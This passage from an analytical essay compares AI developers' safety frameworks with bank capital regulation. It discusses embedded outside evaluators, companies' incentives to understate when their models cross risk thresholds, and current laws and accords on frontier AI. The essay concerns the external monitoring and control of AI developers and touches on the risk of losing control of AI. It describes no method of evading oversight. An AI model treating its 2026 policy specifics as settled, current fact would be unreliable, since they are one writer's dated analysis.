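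The current terms leave several decisions with the companies. EconoTimes reports, for example, that Anthropic decides what is sensitive enough to remove from METR's findings. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

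A company can also make an evaluation ineffective without hiding anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This should work fairly well for a threshold with a measurable definition, but it would work badly for the risk of losing control of AI because, as Cotra argues, there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. A developer could make its claims hard to disprove by keeping them vague.

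The Gujarat trial suggests that evaluators would be more accurate if someone other than the companies they assess chose and paid them. Anthropic accepts part of this principle, since it wants evaluators to be financially independent of those companies. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Governments could charge every large developer a fee, pay evaluators from the proceeds and assign them to companies at random. But random assignment would make little difference at first, because so few organisations are qualified.

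A law could give evaluators more influence without the power to close a company. It could use their finding as the standard result, S, in the floor, so that a developer could disagree with them by one level but not by two. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive published in November, went further and outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training. The bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was more cautious. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate cited in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model.

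Hill also treats bank supervision as an incomplete solution. Supervisors have failed to prevent major bank collapses, and critics often accuse them afterwards of having been too close to the banks. Permanent supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies over smaller competitors.

### Making a crossing cheaper

The remedies so far make it harder for a firm to understate its risk without being caught. Regulators can also reduce what a firm gains by understating it. Colliard recommended making capital requirements less sensitive to the risk a bank reports, because a bank that must hold the same capital either way has no reason to report less risk than it has. The closest AI equivalent is a set of safeguards that every leading developer must maintain regardless of its test results. Crossing a threshold would then add little burden for a developer that has already built them.

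Anthropic's 2026 policy instead requires less of the company after some crossings. The old policy required strong safeguards by default but let Anthropic weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Williams and Freund explain that the new policy starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if competitors do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. When Anthropic crosses its automated research threshold, it must pursue goals in a public roadmap that it describes as "no hard commitments".

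Whether to weaken the consequences of declaring a crossing depends on how many more crossings companies would then declare. Suppose a strict rule prevents 100 units of harm each time a company declares a crossing, but the company declares only 20% of its crossings. The rule then prevents an average of 20 units per crossing. A milder rule that led the company to declare 90% would prevent more harm overall if it prevented more than about 22 units per declaration (20 divided by 0.9). If the company already declared 80% under the strict rule, the milder rule would have to prevent more than about 89. The case for weaker consequences is therefore strong only if the strict rule badly distorts the company's judgment. Karnofsky described heavy pressure at Anthropic but no unreasonable decisions, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

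Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause and then relied on the old policy's exception for competitors, it would have had a reason to claim that its model added little risk to what competitors had already created. A company in that position could report its model's abilities accurately and still understate the danger.

If crossing a threshold had milder consequences, a developer could declare a crossing, get credit for honesty and change very little. Anthropic's November declaration about automated research is consistent with the hope that milder consequences encourage candour, but the company's duties to investors may explain it just as well.

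AI safety frameworks may work better if they separate declaring that a threshold has been crossed from deciding how to respond. The developer would report what its tests found, and a regulator would decide whether the result justified an expensive response. Employees would then have less reason to fear that one alarming score would halt the company. The developer would still expect bad news to lead to a delay, so this would weaken its incentive to miss crossings but not remove it.

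When a company crosses its own safety threshold, much of the harm to it comes from losing ground to competitors. If a rule required every company with a similarly capable model to slow down together, the one that declared first would lose less. Amodei proposes this kind of coordination among companies in democratic countries, and notes that some forms would be legally difficult without government support. Companies might then be tempted to declare a crossing to slow a rival that was ahead, so the rule would need outside tests as well.

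### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank rules can add up different dangers because all the losses are in money. The same capital can absorb a loss on a mortgage, a company loan or a currency trade, so the supervisor needn't know in advance which will fail. AI safeguards are specific to particular dangers. A filter that blocks questions about biological viruses doesn't stop a cyberattack, so a developer can't make up for weak security with a better biology filter. Without a common unit, there is also no natural equivalent of the 72.5% floor, and any rule about "one level" depends on where someone has drawn the levels.

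Bank supervisors can learn from thousands of defaults on company loans. AI developers have seen some serious incidents, but no mass-casualty attack that used their models. Regulators will therefore have to judge developers' tests mainly by whether better tests find things they missed. Regulators can expose a weak test this way, but they can't prove that a strong one is good enough.

AI safety tests also go out of date much faster than banks' models. A bank can use ten years of repayment records to estimate how often similar companies default, because next year's borrowers will resemble last year's. But a new AI model can differ so much from its predecessor that an old test hardly applies. Two years might be a reasonable time for a regulator to approve a bank's model, but if it took that long to approve an AI safety test, every new AI model could be getting a perfect score on the test by then.

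The largest gap is that no regulator approves developers' tests the way supervisors approve banks' internal models. Several of the remedies depend on someone having the power to approve or reject tests. Without it, a developer that did badly on its back-test could keep using the same tests.

AI regulators would have an easier job than bank supervisors in one respect. An AI model is a set of files, so outsiders can rerun a disputed test on the same model as often as they like, if the developer keeps the files and gives them access. Nobody can check a bank's risk estimate by lending to the same company again under identical conditions.

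### What current rules check

Current laws and commitments mostly deal with whether a developer has a framework and follows it, and few address whether the framework's thresholds are sensible or its tests are strong enough.

| Rule | Main demand on developers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | No required audit |
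| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No required audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Write a framework and report to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| White House accord, voluntary | Set up internal controls and a safety team | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

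California and New York require developers to publish a framework and reports on their models' abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic wants federal law to add regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. California's SB 53 also requires quarterly reports to the state on catastrophic risk, Williams and Freund note. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These duties could expose a developer that ignored its own policy, but they would do little about one that followed its policy exactly, tested with a low token limit and found no threshold crossing.

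The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers. If the auditors are only allowed to check whether a developer followed its own framework, they will catch a skipped test but not a badly chosen one. Anthropic's policy already provides for a narrow yearly review of this kind, in which an outside party checks whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments.

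The EU has the closest equivalent to a bank supervisor. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Under the code, developers still define their own risk levels, but they must normally let qualified outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They are exempt if a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they search for suitable evaluators and can't find any. A developer could interpret either exception too broadly. The AI Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, so officials don't have to rely entirely on the developer's results.

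Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company could meet the December date simply by signing a contract. The auditors will also start work a month before the standards are due.

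Making frameworks binding could encourage developers to write weaker ones. If a company can be fined for breaking a promise but not for declining to make one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Banks don't have this option because regulators write the capital requirement.

Anthropic may already provide an example. It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both the compliance framework and the 2026 changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility. This arrangement puts Anthropic's more ambitious promises in the document it can change more freely.

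This is weak evidence that the law caused the difference. Developers also loosened their frameworks when these were entirely voluntary, and a maximum fine of $1 million is small for companies of this size. A company might also retain more ambitious voluntary promises because it has a separate document for the law. But larger fines would make the problem worse, because they would give developers a stronger reason to remove promises from their legal frameworks as well as to fulfill the ones they leave in.

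A legislature could avoid this by setting some of the frameworks' content itself. It could name the dangers that every framework must cover, set a minimum standard for eliciting a model's capabilities, and require developers to publish a reason for each change to a threshold. Developers could still promise more than the minimum. Officials would have to keep the minimum up to date, but developers would know more than they did about which tests had become too easy.
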